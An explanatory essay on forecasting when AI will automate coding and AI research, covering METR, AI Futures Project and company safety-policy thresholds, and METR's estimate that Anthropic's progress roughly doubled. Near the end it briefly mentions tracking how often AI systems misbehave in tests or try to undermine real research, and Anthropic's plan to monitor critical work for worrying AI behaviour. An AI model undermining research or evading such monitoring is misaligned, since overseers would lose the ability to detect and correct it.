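The authors paid titotal $500 but kept to their main conclusion that 2027 was a serious possibility. Titotal concluded that nobody should base life decisions on such a model. The authors replied that people deciding whether to start law school are relying on some guess about AI anyway, and that intuition with a flawed model is better than intuition alone. This is a fair defence of modelling, but it supports using the wide range of dates rather than the median, which a detailed simulation can make look better founded than it is.

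### Effective compute and the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, which replaced the 2025 forecast, predicts the horizon from effective compute, whereas the earlier forecast predicted it from the date. Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train the leading AI, multiplied by a factor for improvements in algorithms and data. If a new algorithm achieves the same performance with half the computation, effective compute doubles.

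The original version of the model first projects how much hardware and how many researchers the leading company will have, and how much AI will help those researchers. From these it calculates the growth of effective compute, and then the date when the company will have enough for the horizon to reach the chosen requirement. This allows the trend to slow or speed up for known reasons. Automated research would tend to speed it up. Lifland told AXRP that AI companies cannot keep increasing their spending and staff at the present rate into the 2030s, so progress would slow without much automation.

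The shape of the curve is still a matter of judgement. One parameter sets how the increase in effective compute needed to double the horizon, measured on a logarithmic scale, changes from one doubling to the next. At 1, the increase stays the same, and at 0.92, Lifland's median when the team was preparing the model, each increase is 8% smaller than the last. Thomas Kwa reported in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* that this parameter could move the date of AC from 2028 to 2049.

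Lifland chose a value by estimating how hard the jumps between various horizons would be, without looking at what his answers implied for the parameter. He also gave some weight to past data. Filan asked whether someone with different intuitions would be just as justified in putting the point of infinite horizons in 2045. Lifland said the dependence on intuition is unavoidable until forecasters find a trend that more of them agree on how to extend.

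Kwa's own model leaves out time horizons and has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It predicts the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, which follows an S-curve as effective compute grows. The share approaches 100% but never reaches it, and humans do the remaining tasks. If AI does a share f of the work almost instantly, research labour becomes 1 / (1 − f) times as productive. Kwa assumed that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which implies that AI made research labour 1.33 to 2 times as productive. In the median simulation, the share reached 99% in 2032. This suggests that forecasts of large-scale automation in the early 2030s don't depend on accelerating time horizons, though Kwa described the parameter values as educated guesses.

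A deeper problem with the horizon method is that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to AC, or even whether any finite horizon does. The AI Futures team acknowledged this in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). A company's engineers can eventually finish nearly all the coding their company needs. An AI with an 80% horizon of a year fails at a fifth of year-long tasks, and if some of those are essential and no human can step in, a longer horizon may not be enough either. AI could also do tidy tasks of any length and still fail at untidy ones. In that case, the trend could continue for years without AI reaching the milestone.

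### Coding uplift and revenue

In August 2026 the team added two other ways to estimate when AC will arrive. It prefers the one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the method tracks the uplift minus 1 and assumes that this gain doubles at a steady rate.

The following illustration uses Kokotajlo's median estimates:

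1. Coding uplift in August 2026 is 2, so the gain is 1.
2. At AC the uplift is 20, so the gain is 19.
3. Going from 1 to 19 takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings.
4. Each doubling takes 5 months, so AC arrives after about 21 months, in May 2028.

Changing one estimate at a time shows which matter most:

| Change to the illustration | Months to AC | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
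| The gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| AC requires an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Present uplift is only 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |

The method's great advantage is that its forecast depends less on the uplift chosen to mark AC. Lifland and colleagues' full model puts that uplift at about 32, and using 32 instead of 20 delays the forecast by less than four months, whereas the range of horizons considered earlier shifts it by 28 months. The present uplift affects the forecast much more, and nobody can measure it well. The figure of 1.04 is the low end of METR's attempt to repeat its randomised trial, and the repeat probably underestimated the benefit. At the other extreme, an Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4.

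The growth rate also comes partly from Anthropic's surveys. Staff put their uplift at 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, about seven months after that model's release, at 4 with Claude Mythos Preview. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of the long-term trend, and Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly out of respect for other forecasters who thought growth was slower. They argue that even if employees exaggerate the gain, the growth rate is still right as long as employees always exaggerate it by the same factor. However, the earlier figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the later one is a geometric mean from a different survey, so some of the increase may come from the change in group or type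 of average.

Epoch AI tried to measure uplift by examining the work of 41 main contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had language models estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the contributors' days included more than 24 estimated hours of work, up from 2% a year earlier. But an engineer without AI would have skipped some of this work or built something simpler, so Epoch AI treats the estimates only as an upper bound on the time saved.

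The other new method uses revenue. The AI Futures Project found that the leading AI company's annual revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The team extends that relationship and guesses what the company would be earning when AC arrives. Revenue is easy to measure and shows that customers find AI useful for work. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much hardware the company reserves for customers, and no particular revenue implies that AI can replace programmers. The team gives uplift the most weight.

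All three methods gave similar dates for AC, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. I give this agreement little weight because the same people chose the parameters for all three, knowing roughly what results they expected, and all three feed into the same model of how effective compute will grow. The team acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased. Its members tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, except for Lifland, who saw the simple uplift model's output before setting his uplift parameters. The overall forecasts also differed more than the methods did, with medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

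### A choice that no company will make

AC has a clearer meaning than "AGI", but the team that defined it didn't always forecast the same thing. Until August 2026, some members estimated when AC would arrive if companies went as fast as they technically could, while the team's written materials implied an allowance for deliberate slowdowns. The team then settled on the first meaning, so anyone estimating when AC will actually arrive still has to account for the chance that governments or companies slow development.

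Of the main arguments that AI is dangerous, only the one about an intelligence explosion requires anything like an automated coder (AC), and an AC wouldn't be enough to cause the explosion, because coding is only part of AI research.

A formula in a note that METR (2026) published in July shows how much this matters. It treats research output as a product of code and everything else:

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

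Y is research output, C is the amount of code, N is the amount of other work and β is the share of working time spent on coding. Suppose β is one half, and AI multiplies the amount of code by 20 but doesn't help with anything else. Research output then rises by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. This is more than the factor of two in the earlier example of a team whose coding time fell to zero, because in METR's formula, extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. For example, researchers with plenty of code can try more ideas. The increase is still much less than 20, and the calculation leaves out the limited hardware for experiments.

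Lifland told AXRP that this hardware would strongly limit what unlimited coding could achieve. If there is a very fast intelligence explosion, he expects it to come mostly from better "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, since better choices get more out of the same hardware.

AC would also be hard to recognise, because no company will have to choose between its engineers and its AI, and none has a reason to give up either. A company that could do without its engineers might still keep them to check for security flaws, take legal responsibility or supervise the agents. If their job has become supervising agents, people may disagree about whether they are still software engineers. Mass layoffs wouldn't prove that AC had arrived, since a company can cut staff to save money.

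The best available substitute is to ask people about the choice. OpenAI asked researchers a similar question in a survey in October, and the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff to keep the best coding agents. Repeating that question for software engineers alone would show whether their answer was approaching 100%. The answers would still be guesses about a situation nobody has experienced, and fewer and fewer engineers remember working without AI.

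How much warning AC gives depends on how quickly the rest of AI research follows. In the *AI 2027* scenario, superintelligence arrives about a year after automated coding, which leaves little time for a new law or treaty. The warning may also be shorter if AC comes soon. Lifland expects short waits before and after AC to go together, because both would mean that AI needs relatively little additional computation and research to improve.

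A lower level of coding uplift would give more notice. In the illustration above, uplift reaches 5 in June 2027, 11 months before AC. The AI Futures team has shifted its focus to a later milestone. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) based its headline forecast on the Superhuman AI Researcher, which can replace the researchers as well as the programmers.

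## Automated AI research and its competing definitions

The AI Futures team moved its main forecast from automating programmers to automating researchers, a milestone closer to what the intelligence explosion argument depends on. If AI could replace only programmers, the number of good researchers a company could hire would still limit its progress. If AI could replace researchers too, the company could add researchers by running more copies, and a better model would improve all of them at once.

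Forecasters use "automated AI research" for several different events. One is AI that could run a laboratory without people, even if very slowly. Others are AI that matters more to the laboratory than its staff do, AI that does 99% of the research tasks, and AI that builds its own successor. These events could be years apart, so an accurate forecast of one may be inaccurate for another.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

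Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, asks what would happen to a field if all the humans left. In every major industry so far, output would stop. Farms depend heavily on machines, but the machines would sit idle if nobody ran them. Cotra names three levels that AI could reach as it comes to need people less:

- Adequacy: AI can make some progress without humans. Losing the humans would still be a disaster, but work would not stop completely.
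- Parity: losing the AI would slow progress more than losing the humans.
- Supremacy: progress would speed up if the humans left. Chess is already like this. A human partner can avoid weakening a computer only by deferring to it on every move, and so adds nothing but cost.

The table shows one laboratory at each of these levels, using invented numbers. At every level, the laboratory's researchers make 10 units of progress a year when they work without AI.

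| Stage | Humans and AI together | AI alone | Loss if the humans leave | Loss if the AI goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 15 | 0 | 100% | 33% |
| Adequacy | 20 | 1 | 95% | 50% |
| Parity | 30 | 11 | 63% | 67% |
| Well past parity | 80 | 64 | 20% | 88% |
| Supremacy | 200 | 210 | a gain of 5% | 95% |

At adequacy, for example, the laboratory makes 20 units of progress. Without its humans it would make 1, a loss of 95%, and without its AI it would make 10, a loss of 50%. The losses add up to 145% because humans and AI make each other more productive, so some of the same progress is counted in both losses. Cotra points out that farmers would probably lose well over 90% of their yields without their machines, yet the machines would produce nothing without the farmers.

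A company that says AI has doubled its research output has therefore not shown that AI could do half the research by itself. In the first row, AI raises output by 50% but could do none of the research alone.

Removing either the AI or the humans leaves the laboratory with what the other can produce alone, so parity arrives when the AI alone would outproduce the humans alone. In this example, the AI would produce 11 units and the humans 10. The company still has good reason to keep its staff, since the humans and the AI produce 30 units together.

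In April 2026 Cotra thought AI research had probably not reached adequacy. If AI agents replaced everyone at an AI company, she expected them to get hopelessly stuck and progress to stop within weeks. But she was not sure, because tens of thousands of agents turning out bad code might move the field forward a little over several years. Testing this would be hard, because a company that handed its research to barely adequate AI would give up nearly all its progress.

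The closest thing to a test so far is a much smaller experiment described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. A team of agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Scores ran from 0%, for a result no better than the weak model's own, to 100%, for matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing.

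The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The winning method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. The experiment is good evidence that agents can make progress on a research problem that comes with a score. A laboratory with no people would also have to decide which problems are worth scoring, and Anthropic reports that its models are still much weaker at choosing goals than at pursuing them.

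### Where the other definitions fall

Earlier in 2026, Cotra had defined full automation of AI research as the point when the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. She calls the threshold arbitrary and places it somewhat beyond parity. The laboratory in the table meets this definition when it is well past parity, because losing its technical staff would then slow its progress by only 20%.

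The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is closer to parity. Lifland and colleagues define it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Parity is the same comparison, but with the company's existing staff. If the world's best researchers could make 25 units of progress in a year, the company's AI would have to make more than 25 alone to count as an SAR. That would happen some time after parity. Even with an SAR, the company might get more done by also using human researchers.

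The 99% automation milestone in Thomas Kwa's model at METR is harder to compare with the other definitions. Kwa conservatively assumes that extra work on one task can't make up for neglecting another. If AI did 99% of the tasks and all the human researchers left, nobody would do the last 1% and progress would stop. A laboratory in the model can therefore automate 99% of its research without reaching adequacy.

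In practice, AI could probably do the remaining tasks badly rather than not at all. If it did them very badly, the laboratory would be barely adequate, and if it did them nearly as well as people, the laboratory might be past parity. The 99% figure doesn't distinguish these cases. Kwa regards the model as a forecast of roughly when an automated coder or an SAR will arrive, and thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it.

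Other forecasts are about AI that can improve itself without people. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) describes the event near the beginning as an AI that could plausibly build its own successor autonomously, and near the end as a leading model that can train its successor autonomously. An AI that repeated its makers' training recipe on more hardware might meet the second description without doing any research. Neither description includes a minimum speed, so the event could come as early as adequacy.

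Clark argues that most AI research is closer to engineering than to inspired invention. Researchers make a system larger, see what breaks, and repair it. AI has become good at much of this work. CORE-Bench tests whether an AI can reproduce the results of published papers from their code, and the best score on its hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. AI was weaker at turning a raw language model into a useful one. On a benchmark of that work, the best systems scored 25% to 28% in April 2026, while the versions made by human experts scored 51%.

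Clark gave only a 30% chance for 2027, because some of the work seems to need a kind of creativity that AI had not clearly shown by May 2026. If the event hasn't happened by the end of 2028, Clark would conclude that current methods have a fundamental deficiency that humans will have to fix. Few forecasters say so plainly what they would learn from being wrong. However, the two descriptions leave some room to argue about whether the event has happened.

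The 60% is Clark's own estimate. *When AI builds itself*, which Clark and Marina Favaro wrote for Anthropic a month later, contains no such probability. They define recursive self-improvement as an AI "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and write that it is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. This definition again requires no particular speed. But the future Anthropic describes with full recursive self-improvement is close to supremacy, because the pace of progress depends entirely on computing power and people mostly check the AI's work.

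Anthropic thinks it more likely that, at least at first, people will still set the direction of research and AI will do most of the rest. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or more. Such a company might not even have reached adequacy, since all that work could depend on the directions the 100 people set.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, called recursive self-improvement (RSI) OpenAI's "new AGI" and noted that the company had published an article about RSI without spelling out the abbreviation. The comparison is fair because people use RSI, like AGI, to describe systems with very different abilities.

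The table gives the main forecasts:

| Definition | Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone makes some progress (adequacy) | Cotra | April 2026 | Within about two years |
| Losing the AI hurts more than losing the humans (parity) | Cotra | April 2026 | Perhaps two years after adequacy |
| Losing all technical staff slows progress by less than 25% | Cotra | April 2026 | Somewhat after parity |
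| AI does 99% of AI research tasks | Kwa | February 2026 | Median 2032 |
| AI could build its successor with no human involved | Clark | May 2026 | 30% by the end of 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 |
| SAR | Kokotajlo | August 2026 | 50% before 2029 |
| SAR | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Likely in 2027 |

Definitions explain only some of the differences between the forecast dates. Lifland and colleagues made their forecast after METR had estimated how much faster Anthropic was making progress, an estimate the others could not have known. They also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much, a condition that Clark does not state. Harder milestones don't always have later dates. Kwa's milestone has the latest date, but in his model a laboratory could reach it without being able to run for a day on AI alone.

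### How a definition can triple the wait

Cotra warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. Her own estimate doubles, from about two years for adequacy to about four for parity. The same two-year difference would hardly matter to someone who expected both in the 2060s.

Even a change in one percentage can have this effect. Take the S-curve in Kwa's model, and suppose that:

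- AI could do 50% of the tasks in January 2026, the top of Kwa's range.
- Effective compute grows 13-fold a year, which combines Kwa's starting rates of 5-fold for software and 2.6-fold for hardware.
- Raising the share from 50% to 73% takes 17 times as much effective compute, which is near the middle of Kwa's range.

AI would then reach 90% of tasks after about 2.4 years, 99% after 5.1 years and 99.9% after 7.7 years. Defining automated research as 99% of tasks instead of 90% would roughly double the wait, and defining it as 99.9% would roughly triple it. This calculation leaves out the speedup in research from automation itself, which would shorten the later steps the most. If that effect is strong enough, all three dates could fall close together and the choice of definition would matter much less.

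So forecasters who disagree about definitions may actually disagree about how fast progress will be near the end. The choice between parity and supremacy as the milestone matters little to someone who expects an intelligence explosion, because one would soon follow the other, but it matters to someone who expects the last few tasks to be hard to automate.

### OpenAI's research intern

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, OpenAI said it aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, it announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the first goal.

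OpenAI's descriptions of the intern changed in the meantime. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* (Bellan, 2025) reported the goal as an "intern-level research assistant". According to *OpenAI Reveals Roadmap to 2028*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it would use massive computation to speed up researchers' work significantly. Altman, the chief executive, added that it would run on hundreds of thousands of AI chips and that OpenAI might completely fail to build it.

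By March 2026 the emphasis had moved to how independently the system could work. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described an autonomous intern that could take on a small number of specific research problems "by itself". According to the news site Hvylya, Pachocki said in the same interview that he wanted a system to which researchers could delegate tasks that "would take a person a few days".

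That spring, a podcast host asked Pachocki how OpenAI would know that it had succeeded. Pachocki replied that an intern differs from a full researcher in how long it can work autonomously and how specific its instructions must be, according to The Transcript Desk's transcript, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. An intern could test a particular idea for improving a model, but nobody could simply tell it to make models better. His answer explains the difference between the two goals well, but it includes no test that would show a system had fallen short of the intern goal.

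In July, The Information asked Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, about progress towards the AI research intern. He said he would already choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most research tasks. If the goal was an AI that researchers would prefer to a human intern, OpenAI may have met it two months early.

The September definition was a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is stricter than the March version in one respect, since a skilled researcher gets more done in a few days than "a person" might. It is looser in others. It replaces "by itself" with "under human direction", although these are compatible if a researcher sets the task and then leaves the agent alone. It also omits the speedup for researchers and the hundreds of thousands of chips. Because it sets no success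 rate, an AI that completed one three-day task in twenty might still qualify.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, made the measurements and graded the result. Most of the measurements concerned how much researchers used agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and agents ran for 3.1 working days for every day a human worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that runs for eight hours and fails still adds a full working day to the total.

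More tellingly, OpenAI reported that several teams had seen fewer people come to the sessions where they helped colleagues with faulty experiments, and one team had stopped holding them. Solving such problems is a large part of a junior researcher's work. Another AI system also judged that agents were succeeding more often than in January. But the agents still often needed help with longer tasks, and high-level planning remained a tiny share of what they did.

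OpenAI had not published a test in advance and only it had the data, so nobody outside the company could have established that it had missed its goal. A test would have been easy to describe. OpenAI could have randomly chosen 50 tasks that its researchers expected to take a skilled colleague about three days, let the agents attempt them without help, and asked outside experts to grade the results.

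Whether the agents passed would probably have depended on the success rate required. OpenAI published success rates for October in a later update on 18 November, and the curve already fitted to those rates gives the agents about a 17% chance of finishing a task of three eight-hour days without help. This is a long extrapolation from tasks of up to eight hours, but it suggests that the agents would have failed a test requiring a 50% success rate and might have passed one requiring 10%. They would have done better with occasional help, which the September definition allows.

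OpenAI had a commercial reason to announce success, but it also called for regulation. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki published an essay at the same time that called for mandatory safety rules and urged AI companies to slow down. The claim is believable if it means that agents can do some well-defined tasks of that length. But it isn't evidence of adequacy, because a system that works under human direction may be useless without humans.

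The goal for March 2028 has begun to change in the same way. In 2025 the goal was an automated researcher that could complete large projects independently, and in March 2026 it was one that could tackle large, complex problems by itself. In September OpenAI described it as a researcher that "can work under human supervision". This may be a safety decision, since a company can supervise an AI that doesn't need supervision. But the new wording would also fit an AI that can work only under supervision, and the difference matters greatly to anyone worried about an intelligence explosion. OpenAI still has more than a year to publish a test that distinguishes the two.

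### Measurements that could settle the question

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. They did not design the metrics to choose between the definitions above, but many of them could help:

| Metric | What it could help settle | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research benchmarks | Whether AI can do 99% of tasks | Most benchmarks test coding |
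| Trials of AI-only, human-only and mixed teams | Adequacy, parity, supremacy, SAR and Cotra's 25% | Cost, and results that depend on the tasks and people chosen |
| Staff surveys | Whether AI can replace an intern | People misjudge how much AI helps them |
| AI's part in major decisions | Whether AI sets the direction of research | Staff may play down AI's part |
| How researchers spend their time | Which tasks still need people | Privacy, and thinking that software can't record |
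| Faults in AI's work, sorted by how much people checked it | Whether AI can work unsupervised | Errors in research may take years to surface |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Whether a company still needs its staff | Hiring also depends on funding and strategy |
| What AI may do without approval | Whether AI could build a successor unaided in practice | Written rules may differ from what people do |

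The trials that compare different teams come closest to Cotra's thought experiment. Any progress by the AI-only team is evidence of adequacy. Beating the human-only team suggests parity, or SAR if the humans are the best in the world. Coming within 25% of the mixed team meets Cotra's earlier definition, and beating the mixed team suggests supremacy.

However, a trial would have to last a long time to be convincing. Cotra expected agents without humans to get stuck over a period of weeks, so they could win every contest lasting a few days and still be unable to run a laboratory. In Anthropic's experiment, people did part of the research themselves by choosing well-defined problems. The organisers of a trial would have to avoid doing the same.

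A survey would cost much less. Chan and colleagues suggest asking how far AI could replace a newly hired junior researcher, which is almost exactly what OpenAI needed to know about its AI intern. Anthropic had already asked its staff something similar about Claude Opus 4.5. The answers would be subjective, but if OpenAI had named the question and the result it was aiming for in October 2025, people could have checked whether it met its goal.

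The list of what AI may do without approval would show a company's policy better than its AI's ability. If a company requires a human signature for every large training run, none of its AI agents will build a successor unaided, even if one could. Clark's forecast is about whether AI is able to do this, so the list could confirm that AI has this ability but could not rule it out.

Two of the other metrics are how a company divides its computing power among activities and what share of its research budget it spends on computing. Automation would probably change the first and raise the second, but so could other factors, such as a change in chip prices. Another metric measures how much less computation a given level of performance requires each year, so it tracks the speed of progress more than whether people or AI systems are responsible for it. The remaining three are about control: how often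 AI systems misbehave in tests, how often they try to undermine real research, and whether a company's safeguards would catch them. These could show that automated research was becoming dangerous even while people disagreed about whether it had arrived.

Companies would collect most of this information themselves, and they may have reasons to distort it. Chan and colleagues worry that a company might understate its automation to avoid government intervention, whereas a company that has promised investors an automated researcher might exaggerate it. They suggest that outside organisations run the surveys with standard questions, and that governments set up confidential reporting for figures companies don't want competitors to see.

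Most of the metrics also record automation only after it has happened, and they may barely register the last step. Chan and colleagues describe a company that has automated nearly everything except one activity, such as setting the overall direction of research. Its figures would show very high automation, but progress would stay slow because everything else had to wait for the people doing that activity. The company might even be hiring more researchers, since each would be more valuable than before. If AI then learned to do the last activity, the company would no longer need its staff, but the share of automated tasks might rise only from 99% to 100%, which would be easy to overlook.

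## Faster AI progress as the milestone

The intelligence explosion argument depends on the speed of AI progress, and a company can automate nearly all of its research without progressing much faster. Some companies and forecasters have therefore made speed the milestone. They ask when AI capabilities will improve, say, twice as fast as they used to, with AI as a main reason. The factor by which progress has sped up is called the acceleration.

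This milestone is defined by AI's effect on the speed of AI progress rather than by what AI can do, as the automated coder and Superhuman AI Researcher milestones are. It doesn't require agreement on when research counts as automated, and it covers AI that makes researchers much faster without replacing any of them. The drawback is that the evidence comes late, because a company can't be sure that a year's progress was unusually fast until much of the year has passed. The company also has to choose a measure of capability and an earlier period for comparison, then work out how much of the change came from AI rather than from other causes, such as hiring more people.

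### Thresholds in company policies

The leading AI companies publish policies that name dangerous capabilities and set out how the company will respond to each. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all included thresholds for capabilities in AI research, and each has used the speed of AI progress in at least one of those thresholds.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI must then meet a high standard of security. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it can improve itself recursively. OpenAI would recognise this by either a superhuman research agent or several months of generational improvements, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, at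 five times the 2024 pace. OpenAI committed to halting further development at that point until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines two levels without using such a number. The lower level is AI whose use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. The higher level is AI that can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. The framework calls for tighter security at both levels, and the company planned to review the safety case for using such models widely inside Google.

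Anthropic has changed its safety policy more than once. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. That version set a threshold for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and a higher one based on the speed of AI progress. AI would cross the higher threshold if effective compute grew as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic put the average at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold, growth in one year.

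Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Anthropic then replaced that policy with a substantially different one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and covers the events of late 2026.

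There are now two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold, as Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, which has three conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would see in two years at the baseline rate. The baseline takes account of both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help.
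2. It is plausible that automating research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
3. If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Anthropic adds that doubling the pace of progress "is not the same idea" as doubling researchers' productivity, which would be much easier.

The three companies could therefore disagree about whether the same speedup counts as reaching the milestone. If AI had doubled the pace of progress at each of them, Anthropic would have reached its threshold, and Google DeepMind could reasonably say it had reached its lower threshold. OpenAI would still be far from the fivefold speed in its Critical level.

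They would also have promised different things. At its threshold, Anthropic plans to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it records all critical AI development work and uses AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and internal tests that find more ways around its safeguards than all its bug-bounty participants combined. None of these plans is a pause. Anthropic recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Zinner quotes it as saying that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

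### The weakness of the earlier evidence

Anthropic's assessments show why it needed a threshold for speed as well as one for replacing people. In February 2026 it argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. In May, METR found two faults in that argument. The staff survey was weak, and Anthropic hadn't allowed for acceleration short of full automation. These faults are connected, because a survey that asks whether a model could replace a researcher can miss an acceleration. Everyone might answer no even if they were all working twice as fast with the model's help.

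Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters more in a small sample. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. Later evidence persuaded it, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. METR recommended a larger survey with more answer options, and more indicators that would change early.

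Outsiders could check little of this. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that Anthropic's case relied substantially on unpublished tests, unpublished monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the survey, which the company had released only in summary.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's next study of Anthropic was much more thorough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse data. The Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown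 calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) adds that METR relies on donations.

METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR could include models that Anthropic had never released because it knew when each had become available to most of the company's employees. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this date puts unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

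AECI scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the estimate is right, Anthropic made almost as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate.

The unreleased models are evidence that the change in pace is lasting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. The newer internal models continue the steeper trend, which is hard to explain as a single jump. Including them also raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in a recent Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

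Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised if the true factor was nearer 1.3 or 3. According to Bot Mutiny, this judgement drew on more than the index, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

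The reader therefore has to trust METR to some extent. There are reasons to do so, since it published an estimate with a wide range, admitted that its team disagreed, and complained about the redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. But METR depends on AI companies for access, and it acknowledged that it might lose access later for criticising redactions. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and making models safe.

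### What the factor of 1.9 depends on

The acceleration factor is the recent rate of progress divided by the earlier rate, so a slow earlier period can make it look large. METR listed an unusually slow stretch before late 2025 as one reason it might have overestimated the change. When it included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the index did understate the earlier models, some of the apparent acceleration comes from scoring the recent ones more accurately.

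The policy also requires comparing the recent pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI was helping much, whereas METR compared it with the average over 19 months. To use invented numbers, suppose the index rose by an average of 12 points a year over those months, but by 15 points a year in the fastest sustained stretch. A recent rate of 23 points a year would be 1.9 times the average but only about 1.5 times the fastest stretch.

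The average may be too low. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several curves against data since 2023 and found that the best fit was one trend for ordinary models and another, two to three times steeper, for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, after about eleven of METR's 19 baseline months. Part of the acceleration after October 2025 could therefore be the normal pace for reasoning models, compared with a period that mostly lacked them.

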